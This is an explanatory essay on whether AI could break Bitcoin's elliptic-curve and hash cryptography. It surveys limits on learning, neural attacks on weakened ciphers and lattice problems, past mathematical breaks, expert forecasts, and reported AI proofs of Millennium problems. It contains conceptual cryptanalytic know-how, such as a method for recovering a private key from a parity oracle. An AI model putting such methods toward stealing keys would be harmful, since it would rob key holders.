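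By November 2025, a system had solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in over a million moves without an error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). It split the task into single moves and had the model vote on each. A model that gets one step in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of completing a million steps. If five independent attempts vote on every step, the majority is wrong about once in 100 million steps.

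Neither side's result is much evidence about Bitcoin keys. The algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so a model that makes a mistake at move 40 is carrying out a known procedure unreliably, and a model that writes a correct program may be repeating one from its training data. The failures exposed a weakness in the models of early 2025, but organising the same kind of model better largely removed it.

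### Functions that no one can learn from examples

Cryptography offers a more exact version of the doubt, which would apply to any learner. In 1984 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined pseudorandom functions, which are families of functions with one member for each secret key. In their test, an outsider submits inputs and sees outputs, which come either from a function with a randomly chosen key or from a machine that picks a random output for each new input and repeats it if the input recurs. The family is pseudorandom if no fast method can tell the two apart noticeably better than guessing.

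They also showed how to build such a family from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into one twice as long. No fast test can tell the longer string from coin tosses. The secret key sits at the top of a branching tree. The generator stretches it, and the left half of the result goes down the left branch and the right half down the right branch. The same happens at each new fork. The input gives the route, so 011 means left, right, right, and the string at the end is the output. With 128-bit inputs the tree has 2¹²⁸ endpoints, but reaching any one of them takes only 128 stretches.

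Suppose a neural network trained on a million inputs and outputs could predict one bit of a new output 51 per cent of the time. The outsider could then use the network to tell the function from a random one, because it would almost never score 51 per cent over 40,000 new inputs if the bits were coin tosses. So if the family is pseudorandom, no fast training method can produce even a network this weak.

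In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant extended the argument to much simpler functions, including some that a neural network with a fixed number of layers can compute. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt random messages to create unlimited pairs of encrypted and original text. If a program could learn to decrypt from those pairs, anyone could read anyone's messages. So if the system is secure, no efficient program can learn from such pairs to decrypt even slightly better than by guessing. The owner of the private key could write down a small network that decrypts, but no efficient training method will find it.

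### A million addresses

Training examples are just as easy to generate for Bitcoin. Anyone can choose a million private keys, compute their addresses and train a network to predict the key from the address.

The private keys 2 and 3 are 10 and 11 in binary, so they differ in a single bit. The 160-bit hashes in their addresses begin with 06afd46b and 7dd65592 in hexadecimal, and they differ in 84 bits. Two random strings of that length would differ in about 80.

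A network generalizes by treating similar inputs similarly, but similar addresses do not have similar private keys. The closest of the network's million training examples to a new address will typically still differ from it in about 50 bits. That example's private key will match the key being sought in about half its bits, which is no better than random guessing. Even if the network memorises its examples perfectly, the chance that a random new address is among them is about 7 in 10⁴³.

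An attacker could recover a whole private key using a network that reliably tells from a public key whether the private key is odd or even. The attacker runs the network on the public key K, subtracts the base point G if the output is "odd", halves the resulting point and repeats. Halving is easy on a curve with an odd number of points. On the small curve with 31 points, half of any point P is 16P, because doubling 16P gives 32P, which equals P. For the private key 20, the outputs would be even, even, odd, even, odd. Written from right to left with 0 for even and 1 for odd, they give 10100, which is 20 in binary. On secp256k1 the attacker would need to run the network at most 256 times. So if the discrete logarithm problem is hard, no efficient training can produce a network that reliably predicts even this one bit.

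### Networks trained on cipher data

Neural networks have had some success against weakened ciphers. In 2019 Aron Gohr attacked Speck32/64, a small cipher that scrambles 32 bits at a time with a 64-bit key in 22 rounds. Researchers usually start with versions that have fewer rounds. Gohr encrypted pairs of messages that always differed in the same chosen way, using a random key for each pair, and mixed the results with random data. He trained a network on ten million examples to distinguish the encrypted pairs from the random data, and compared it with a conventional method based on a complete table of how differences spread through the cipher.

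| Rounds of Speck | Correct answers, neural network | Correct answers, conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 61.6% | 59.1% |
| 8 | 51.4% | 51.2% |

To find a key, the attacker guesses the part used in the last round, undoes that round and uses the network to estimate whether the result looks like real cipher output. Gohr recovered keys for 11 rounds with work equivalent to about 2³⁸ encryptions, against 2⁴⁶ for the best earlier attack. The network was using a pattern that specialists had overlooked. In 2021 Benamira, Gerault, Peyrin and Tan explained much of that pattern and built a conventional method that did nearly as well. But the table also shows that the network's accuracy falls quickly as rounds are added. At eight rounds it is barely better than chance, and the full cipher has 22.

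Later work has mostly refined this method. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) applies it to two other small ciphers, using pairs of messages in which one is a rotated and slightly altered copy of the other. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) restricts the weights in Gohr's network to −1, 0 and 1, so that simple logic can replace computationally intensive multiplication.

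Other researchers have turned to "learning with errors", a problem that underlies several systems meant to withstand quantum computers. The secret is a list of numbers. For each sample, the owner picks a random list, multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the secret and adds up the products. The owner then adds a small random error and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number q. If q is 17, the secret is (1, 0, 1) and the random list is (3, 5, 9), the products add up to 12, and an error of 1 makes the result 13. Without the errors, anyone could find the secret with school algebra.

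In *SALSA*, Wenger and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the final number from the random list. They then recovered the secret by giving the partly trained network specially chosen lists. For example, if a list has one large entry and zeros elsewhere, the prediction reveals whether the secret has a 1 or a 0 in that place. The method worked for secrets of up to 128 entries with at most four ones. There are only about 11 million such secrets, few enough for a laptop to try them all.

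Two follow-ups in 2023, PICANTE and VERDE, recovered much larger secrets. PICANTE recovered secrets of 350 entries with up to 60 ones (there are some 10⁶⁸ possible secrets with 60 ones), and VERDE reached 512 entries. As *NoMod* (2025) explains, PICANTE owed its advance to lattice reduction, a conventional technique that combines samples into new ones that are easier to learn from. The *NoMod* attack treats samples that have wrapped around q as corrupted data and fits a straight-line formula to the rest, so a model no longer has to learn remainders. It recovered secrets in some settings modelled on Kyber, the system behind NIST's main post-quantum standard for exchanging keys, but only when most entries of the secret were zero, whereas most entries in real Kyber keys are nonzero.

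In these experiments, the networks succeeded when a weakened cipher or a sparse secret produced a statistical pattern, and people supplied much of the mathematics that exposed it. Full-strength SHA-256 and secp256k1 have no known pattern of this kind for a network to learn.

### Learning an inverse and deriving an algorithm

A learner that relies on similarity fails when changing one input bit changes about half the output, but a function with this property is not necessarily secure. One example is a reversible scrambler with 256 input bits and 256 output bits, where each output bit records whether a fixed, random half of the input contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing one input bit changes about half the output, just as with an address.

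Ordinary training fails on this scrambler. A network that has identified all but one of the relevant input bits still predicts no better than chance, so partial progress does not reduce its error. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) shows that the gradient, which normally guides training, carries almost no information in such cases. But someone who knows how the scrambler works can write each example as a set of linear equations. About 260 examples are enough to find every rule by elimination, and a computer can then reverse the scrambler in a fraction of a second.

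A learned inverse comes from fitting a network to pairs of inputs and outputs, while a derived algorithm comes from studying how the function works. The theorem about pseudorandom functions concerns an outsider who sees only inputs and outputs and does not know the key. But Bitcoin's functions have no hidden key, and anyone can read the equation of the curve and the code of the hashes. Pollard derived his method by reasoning about collisions, not by fitting a model to solved examples.

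An AI can likewise read the mathematics, propose an attack, write it as a program and test it on curves small enough to solve. It doesn't use the million pairs for this, so it doesn't matter that a network learns nothing from them. Before the end of 2026, AI systems had found proofs of long-open conjectures by this kind of reasoning.

The unlearnability theorems cannot rule out such an attack, because they assume that the cryptography is secure. If an AI derived a fast way to recover private keys, the theorems would still be true, but their assumption would be false for Bitcoin. If no fast method exists, an AI cannot find one by reasoning or by training.

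One doubt remains. A model that derives an algorithm still relies on the mathematics in its training data, and an attack on secp256k1 might need an idea far removed from anything there. There is no theorem for measuring how far, and human mathematicians face the same uncertainty.

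## The view that better mathematics could remove the hardness

When cryptographers call a task infeasible, they usually mean that nobody knows a fast enough way to do it. People who hold the third view accept the figures in the argument from arithmetic, but they take 2¹²⁸ to be the number of steps Pollard's method requires, and think a better method might require far fewer. Mathematicians have found such methods for other systems several times, and an AI that produces a lot of new mathematics might find more.

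### Why nobody has a proof of security

No one has proved that any widely used public-key system is secure, and such a proof would also settle P versus NP. If P equaled NP, an attacker with Alice's public key could find her private key one binary digit at a time. The attacker would first ask whether the private key begins with 0. Anyone who has the private key can check the answer quickly, so the question belongs to NP, and by assumption a fast method would answer it. With the first digit fixed, the attacker would ask about the second, and would have the whole key after 256 questions. The same procedure would reverse any function that is quick to compute, so no public-key system would be secure.

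Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, describes a proof that P and NP differ as necessary but not sufficient for secure cryptography. The early public-key system that Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built in 1978 shows why. It relied on the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total, which is among the hardest problems in NP. But the owner of the private key had to be able to decrypt, so the lists contained a disguised pattern that made the problem easy. Adi Shamir found a fast way to exploit that pattern in 1982, although this did not make the general problem any easier.

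Most cryptographic "security proofs" show only that breaking a system would also solve some other problem that people believe to be hard. AI Frontiers points out that this belief has already failed once for the problems behind most public-key encryption, when Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for them in 1994.

### What ideas have saved attackers

Most of the reduction in the work these attacks require came from new mathematics. The earlier figures are the estimates people relied on when they designed or used the systems.

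| Target | Earlier estimate | Cost of the later attack | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring a 200-digit number | 1.2 × 10²³ operations | about 5 × 10¹⁸ processor cycles | 2005 |
| A "128-bit" system based on a small-characteristic field | 2¹²⁸ steps | about 52,000 hours on one processor core | 2014 |
| Two inputs with the same MD5 hash | 2⁶⁴ hashes | about 2³⁹ hashes | 2004 |
| Two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash | 2⁸⁰ hashes | about 2⁶³ hashes | 2017 |
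| A private key in the smallest version of SIKE | comparable to finding a 128-bit AES key | about one hour on one processor core | 2022 |

Faster machines also sped up factoring, but their effect can be separated from that of better algorithms. The inventors of RSA estimated in 1978 that a 200-digit number would take 3.8 billion years to factor at a million operations a second. The team that factored one in 2005 used the equivalent of about 75 years on a single 2.2-gigahertz processor. Even if one of the 1978 operations took only one processor cycle, better algorithms had cut the work more than 20,000-fold. The rest of the speedup came from faster processors working in parallel.

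### The number field sieve

Modern factoring methods look for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. For example, when divided by 1,649, the squares of 41 and 43 leave remainders of 32 and 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Multiplying 41 by 43 gives 1,763, which leaves a remainder of 114. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder, which means 1,649 divides (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

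The trick worked because 32 and 200 are products of 2s and 5s, so it was easy to see how to combine them into a square. For a large target, most of the work is finding enough remainders that have only small prime factors. In the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981, the remainders are about as large as the square root of the target, and few numbers of that size have only small prime factors.

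In 1988 Pollard, who had also found the rho method, proposed working in a number system that includes, for example, the cube root of 2 as well as the whole numbers. He and others developed this into the number field sieve over the following years. Each candidate now has to break up into small factors in both systems, but the numbers involved are so much smaller that this happens more often. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, the standard formulas, without their smaller correction terms, give about 2¹⁴⁶ steps for the quadratic sieve and 2¹¹⁷ for the number field sieve, which is hundreds of millions of times fewer.

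### Discrete logarithms in small-characteristic fields

Some cryptographers had built systems on discrete logarithms in small-characteristic fields, whose elements are polynomials with coefficients from a small set, such as 0 and 1. In 2012 a Japanese team set a record by solving a 923-bit case, which took 252 processor cores 148 days, or almost 900,000 core-hours. In May 2013 Antoine Joux solved a 6,168-bit case in under 550 core-hours, though he chose a field with a convenient form.

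Attackers in these fields need many equations between polynomials that split into simple factors. Earlier methods tried one polynomial after another and kept the few that split. The new methods start from an expression that always splits. For example, if coefficients are remainders after division by 5, then x⁵ − x = x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4). Substituting other expressions for x gives many more equations with little computation.

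In June 2013 Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Joux and Emmanuel Thomé showed how to use such equations to rewrite any polynomial in terms of others of half its degree. About ten rounds reduce a polynomial of degree 1,000 to simple ones. The number of polynomials grows in each round, so the total running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows like n raised to a multiple of log n. This grows faster than any fixed power of n but far slower than an exponential.

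The practical effect seemed modest at first, and one 2013 analysis estimated that a system designed for 128-bit security still had about 95 bits. Early in 2014, Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel broke that system outright. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) expects similar progress on a quasi-polynomial quantum attack that an AI found on structured lattice problems, the basis of some post-quantum systems. The attack's large constant factors make it impractical, but he writes that these "can be and very often are improved".

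The 2013 idea does not carry over to secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses. For that curve's prime, the corresponding expression would have about 2²⁵⁶ factors. No one knows a useful way to split a point on such a curve into simpler points, as one splits a polynomial into factors.

### Collisions in MD5 and SHA-1

A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Because of the birthday effect, a generic attack on a 128-bit hash such as MD5 finds one in about 2⁶⁴ attempts. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced MD5 collisions that took about an hour each to find on an IBM server. They looked for pairs of messages with a chosen difference whose effects would cancel out by the end of the calculation. This almost never happens with random messages, so Wang's team chose parts of the messages to make the early cancellations certain and left only the later ones to chance.

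Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a similar attack on SHA-1 in 2005. It cut the number of steps from 2⁸⁰ to about 2⁶⁹, which was still too many for anyone to carry out at the time. Twelve years of refinements and faster hardware made a practical attack possible in 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

To open Alice's address, a thief must match a hash that already exists, which is harder than finding a collision. Even for MD5, the best published attack of that kind takes about 2¹²³ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for guessing. Past collisions are a reason for caution about hash functions in general, but they give little reason to expect that anyone will reverse Bitcoin's.

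### SIKE and a theorem from 1997

SIKE's private key describes a path through a large network of elliptic curves. Each user publishes the curve at the end of their path and where the path sends certain points, because two users could not otherwise agree on a shared key. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru realised that these extra points could be used to find the path. They used a theorem, published by Ernst Kani in 1997, that describes when two elliptic curves can be "glued" into a particular kind of higher-dimensional object. The theorem let them test a guess about one small part of the path without knowing the rest.

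In the smallest version of SIKE, one user's path has 137 steps with about three choices at each, so there are about 2²¹⁷ possible paths. An attacker who can check each step separately needs only a few hundred tests. A combination lock would have the same weakness if it clicked whenever one dial was right. Castryck and Decru ran such an attack on a single core of a processor model from 2013.

David Jao, one of SIKE's designers, said afterwards that someone could have noticed the attack at any time. He added that many cryptographers, himself included, know less of the relevant mathematics than they should. The design behind SIKE had been public for 11 years and Kani's theorem for 25, but finding the attack took someone who knew both and thought to combine them.

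### More attackers with wider knowledge

Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, is a small specialty, and a new proposal may get serious attention from only a few people. AI could supply many more hours of this work. The conference talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) reserves the name "AI cryptanalysis" for work in which language models analyse the algorithm itself.

HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard, had been through two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a Claude model then found a much better attack. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours, and the computing cost around $100,000. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that doubling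 the key sizes could in theory repair the scheme. Even so, a hundred such investigations would cost only about $10 million, and Mowshowitz's *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026) describes the effort that had gone into cracking encryption as tiny compared with the effort on AI in general.

A model can also combine fields that few people study together. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture using advanced results from algebraic number theory, a subject far from plane geometry (Aaronson, 2026). It found arrangements with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is around 10⁻³⁸.

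The same kind of connection broke SIKE, but the size of ε shows why a mathematical breakthrough may be useless to a thief. Any improvement to the exponent, however small, was enough to refute the conjecture. Lowering the exponent by so little in an attack on Bitcoin keys would save no time.

Progress may also grow more slowly than the number of hours worked, because a thousand copies of one model have read the same material and may overlook the same idea. Human mathematicians differ in what they know and what they find worth trying.

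### Drake's warning and Aaronson's prediction

On 7 October 2026, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, gave the best-known warning. He wrote that it was reasonable to prepare for a break of ECDSA, the signature scheme that protects most bitcoins, before quantum computers can manage one, and "in the worst case in months not years". *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'* (Torpey, 2026) quotes his definition of a break as recovering a private key in, say, a week on existing hardware such as a large cluster of graphics processors. *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) gives his reason as the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

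EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) reports Drake's later estimates of the danger. He thinks no state can yet break 100-bit security, a state may be able to break 80-bit security, and a large cluster could break about 60 bits. Bitcoin's curve now has about 128 bits, so an attack that reduced it to 60, as he fears, would have to be about 3 × 10²⁰ times faster than Pollard's. The attacks on SIKE and on small-characteristic fields brought speedups of that order, but the early attacks on SHA-1 brought far smaller ones. Drake expects RSA to fall first, then discrete logarithms in finite fields, then elliptic curves. This order is plausible because attackers already have structural methods for the first two.

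Aaronson, who teaches computer science at the University of Texas at Austin and used to work for OpenAI, went further in one respect. AI had just proved a series of theorems about the limits of computation, and he expected surprising new algorithms to follow. On 25 November, he predicted in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) that "some of those algorithms will break currently deployed cryptosystems". Several sources had also made him "virtually certain" that the AI companies had unpublished results in cryptography, though he was much less sure what those results were.

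Two days later Aaronson wrote that it would take "astonishing" luck for every current system to survive the work of AI mathematicians undamaged. This claim is about the systems as a group. If ten independent systems each had a 90 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that all ten would survive would be about 35 per cent, though each one would probably be safe. Aaronson named no system that he expected to be broken, and EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reports that he dismissed a rumour about fast factoring.

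### How much survival proves

Many cryptographers reply that the systems people rely on most have a far better record than SIKE or HAWK. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, and NIST adopted AES in 2001. The best published attack on the full 128-bit version of AES is only about four times faster than trying every key. Anyone who could recover Bitcoin private keys would also stand to gain an enormous reward. Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, said in October 2026 that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics of elliptic curves had weakened. According to Stone, Lindell also argued that an AI's success with hard theorems does not show that it can solve the particular problem behind ECDSA.

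Lindell's first point may be out of date, though his second still holds. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that AI models had found a major weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography.

Even without that news, the years a system has survived would be an imperfect measure of its strength. Before 2013, the best methods for small-characteristic fields had improved only gradually since Don Coppersmith's 1984 advance. Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, so nobody knows how much work has gone into attacking a long-standing system. Attackers may also keep their successes secret. IBM's designers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, in 1974, but the public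 learned of it only around 1990. In the 1990s mathematicians also found fast attacks on two special families of elliptic curves, which designers have avoided since.

Experts' confidence is also weak evidence, though they can err in either direction. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω is 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is 9/4, which means the problem is harder than those colleagues had thought.

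Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, can illustrate how the chance of breaking elliptic-curve cryptography depends on the amount of work done. If we treat the record as 40 years of equal work without a break, and assume that every possible yearly chance of success seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of a break in the next such year is 1 in 42, or about 2 per cent. If AI does another 40 years' worth of work in that one year, the chance rises to 40 in 81, or about 49 per cent.

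The answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. Someone who started with even odds that no feasible attack exists would, after the same 40 failures, put the chance of a break during those extra 40 years' worth of work at only about 1 per cent. Both calculations also assume that an AI would do more of the same kind of work people have already done. If AI tries ideas that human specialists would not have tried, the specialists' failures are weaker evidence about its chances.

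Surviving attacks by AI will be stronger evidence that a cryptographic system is secure. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in July, Green argued that AI was learning cryptanalysis at an ideal time, because the world was already replacing its public-key systems and had not settled on all the new ones. He wrote that in the best case, people would gain real confidence in the mathematical problems they had chosen for these systems. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all of those problems.

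## Which Millennium problems AI has solved

The three views first disagree about whether an AI can settle a question that the best mathematicians could not. The argument from arithmetic doesn't rule this out, since a clever proof may not need an enormous search. But people who think a model cannot go beyond its training data would expect it to fail at the Millennium problems, because the data contained no solutions to copy.

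Between September and November 2026, AI systems and mathematicians working with them settled two of the problems.

| Problem | Status in early December 2026 | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Perelman proved it in 2002–2003, without AI | Experts read the proof |
| Navier–Stokes problem | AI-generated proofs show that smooth flows can break down | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge proved it with the AI model Claude | Lean and several independent kernels |
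| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Open | |
| Hodge conjecture | Open | |
| Yang–Mills existence and mass gap | Open | |
| P versus NP | Open | |

### How a flow can blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. In *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the official description of the problem, Fefferman (2022) explains that each small piece of fluid accelerates in response to pressure, friction with the fluid around it and any outside force, such as gravity. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth, with no jumps, kinks or infinite speeds, stays smooth forever. If it does not, the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit as the flow approaches the moment it stops being smooth, called the blowup time.

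A much simpler equation shows how a quantity can become infinite in a finite time. Suppose a number y grows at the rate y² − y. The y² term lets y speed up its own growth, as moving fluid can, and the subtracted y acts like friction. If y starts at 0.5, the subtracted y is larger than y², so y shrinks towards zero. If y starts at 2, it reaches about 5.7 at time 0.5 and 318 at time 0.69, then becomes infinite at about 0.693.

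Mathematicians already knew that, in three dimensions, a small enough starting flow stays smooth forever and any smooth starting flow stays smooth for at least a short time. They did not know whether friction is always enough to keep a flow smooth forever.

A fluid's limited energy does not rule out a blowup. A swirl half as wide contains an eighth as much fluid, so it can move twice as fast with half the energy. According to the equations, it also changes four times as quickly. If each swirl could produce a half-sized copy of itself, and the first took one second to do so, the infinite series would take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds. In two dimensions, the smaller swirl would need as much energy as the larger one. This is one reason the two-dimensional problem is easier, and mathematicians solved it long ago.

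The Clay institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. According to (A) and (B), every smooth starting flow stays smooth when no outside force acts on it. (A) concerns a fluid that fills all of space, and (B) concerns a flow that repeats in every direction. According to (C) and (D), in the same two settings, some smooth starting flow breaks down under some smooth outside force. Fefferman offers this choice to give solvers "reasonable leeway".

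### OpenAI's proof with an outside force

An outside force makes a blowup easier to arrange. A mathematician can write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equations and define the force as whatever makes the two sides balance. For most such flows, the force also becomes infinite or jagged at the blowup time. The official conditions exclude this, because they require the force to stay smooth at all times and die away at large distances. The mathematician therefore has to design a flow whose own motion causes most of the blowup.

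Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked on such designs for several years. Tao (2026) explains that they build a solution in stages by adding small, localized ripples to an existing flow. The larger flow amplifies each ripple exponentially, so that the ripple dominates the motion by the time the next stage begins. The ripples have little effect on the larger flow.

The forces in their earlier results were not completely smooth. Tao (2026) recounts in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* that Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, built on that work and obtained blowup with a smooth force for three related sets of equations. They made heavy use of AI models. One of the three sets was the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. None of the results solved the Millennium problem,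 which requires friction.

On 8 September 2026, hours after Buckmaster described that work, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) contains a written proof and a Lean version. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and computing and electricity cost $10 million or more. If every agent ran throughout, their combined running time was about 100 years.

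The proof establishes statements (C) and (D), so it solves the problem as the Clay Institute posed it. It leaves (A) and (B) open, because a fluid that breaks down under an outside force might still stay smooth without one.

According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces the idea for that method to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa rather than to either side.

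A paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the written proof of OpenAI's theorem with the Lean proof and found that the two do not correspond, according to Torres's summary in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). A Lean proof can establish a theorem even if the accompanying prose takes another route or contains a mistake. The Lean proof supports OpenAI's theorem, but people who want to learn why the theorem is true cannot assume that the written argument is equally reliable.

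### The proof without a force

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. They first used a computer to construct an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes this strategy as one that specialists had expected might work.

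An approximate calculation can lead to an exact proof if its error stays within known limits. For example, 1.414² is less than 2 and 1.415² is more, so an exact square root of 2 must lie between 1.414 and 1.415, even though nobody has written out all its digits. The proof for fluids needs a far more elaborate version of this step because the unknown is an entire flow rather than a single number.

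A force of zero is smooth, so this result also counts as a breakdown under the official wording. It goes further than OpenAI's because it refutes the idea that a fluid with no force applied to it always flows smoothly. Buckmaster and Alpöge have a Lean version of the proof, and Tao considers their paper technically readable but not yet properly written. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blowup without a force for the Euler equations, in a paper that is easier to read.

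Real water will not reach infinite speed. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real fluids are made of molecules, so the equations no longer describe them near a blowup. In a post from before the announcements, Tao (2026) said that a blowup would not radically change how people model the weather or climate. Engineers already know from experience where their fluid simulations are reliable.

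### Zeros and the critical line

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is first defined as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. For s = 2, the sum is about 1.645. The input s can also be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part and can be plotted as a point on a plane. The sum is finite only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1.

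The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these the trivial zeros. All the others, the nontrivial zeros, lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The two closest to the horizontal axis have real part 1/2 and imaginary parts of about 14.13 and −14.13. The hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2 and so lies on a vertical line called the critical line.

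These zeros control how regularly the prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate, based on logarithms, gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error for a million cannot exceed about 550, and that the error for larger numbers grows only a little faster than their square root. Each zero adds a wave to the error, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. Near 10²⁴, the hypothesis limits the error to about 2 × 10¹². A zero with real part 0.7 would add a wave that grows like x^0.7, and x^0.7 is about 6 × 10¹⁶ when x is 10²⁴.

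Computers had confirmed that roughly the first twelve trillion nontrivial zeros are on the line. But there are infinitely many, so checking them individually could never prove the hypothesis.

### The proof by Alpöge and Claude

An earlier attempt with Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but produced a new result about the zeros, Anthropic reported in August 2026.

On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and an uncommented Lean archive. The archive has 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. The archive also proves a generalized hypothesis for a family of functions similar to the Riemann zeta function, which describe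 primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The first and longest bounds certain weighted sums over the primes. The bound grows only slightly faster than the square root of x and holds throughout some intervals from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as desired. The second part shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would make the sums exceed that bound somewhere. The third uses the symmetry of the nontrivial zeros about the line. A zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7, so ruling out zeros to the right of the line also rules them out to the left.

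The new proof obtains the ceiling by adapting a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, and a tenfold zero counts as ten of them. So if such a polynomial has a tenfold zero at every solution of some equation, the equation has at most ten solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a tenfold zero, so the new proof imitates one with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the length of the sum, so a sum over numbers up to 10¹² needs roughly a million lifts.

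### The checks in Lean

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof that an AI writes in Lean. In Torres's summary, the first is whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians have in mind. The others are whether the files compile, whether they really prove that theorem, and whether the proof takes advantage of a bug in the kernel, the program that checks each step. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four criteria.

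Alpöge used a statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics for Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that included it. The statement is that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a trivial zero, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because zeta has no finite value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Experts in Lean and in number theory had examined the definition, and it was written before the proof existed, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof.

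Dozens of people then compiled the archive and obtained the same exported proof, a long list of elementary logical steps. One of them, the University of Waterloo mathematician Michael Rubinstein, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. According to Maier, a search of the text found no "sorry" placeholders and no new axioms.

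Even so, a file in the 17 million lines might redefine zeta as a function with no nontrivial zeros, which would make the final theorem trivially true. To rule this out, the community put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, as Lean's developers recommend. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's archive proves exactly that statement. Rubinstein also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

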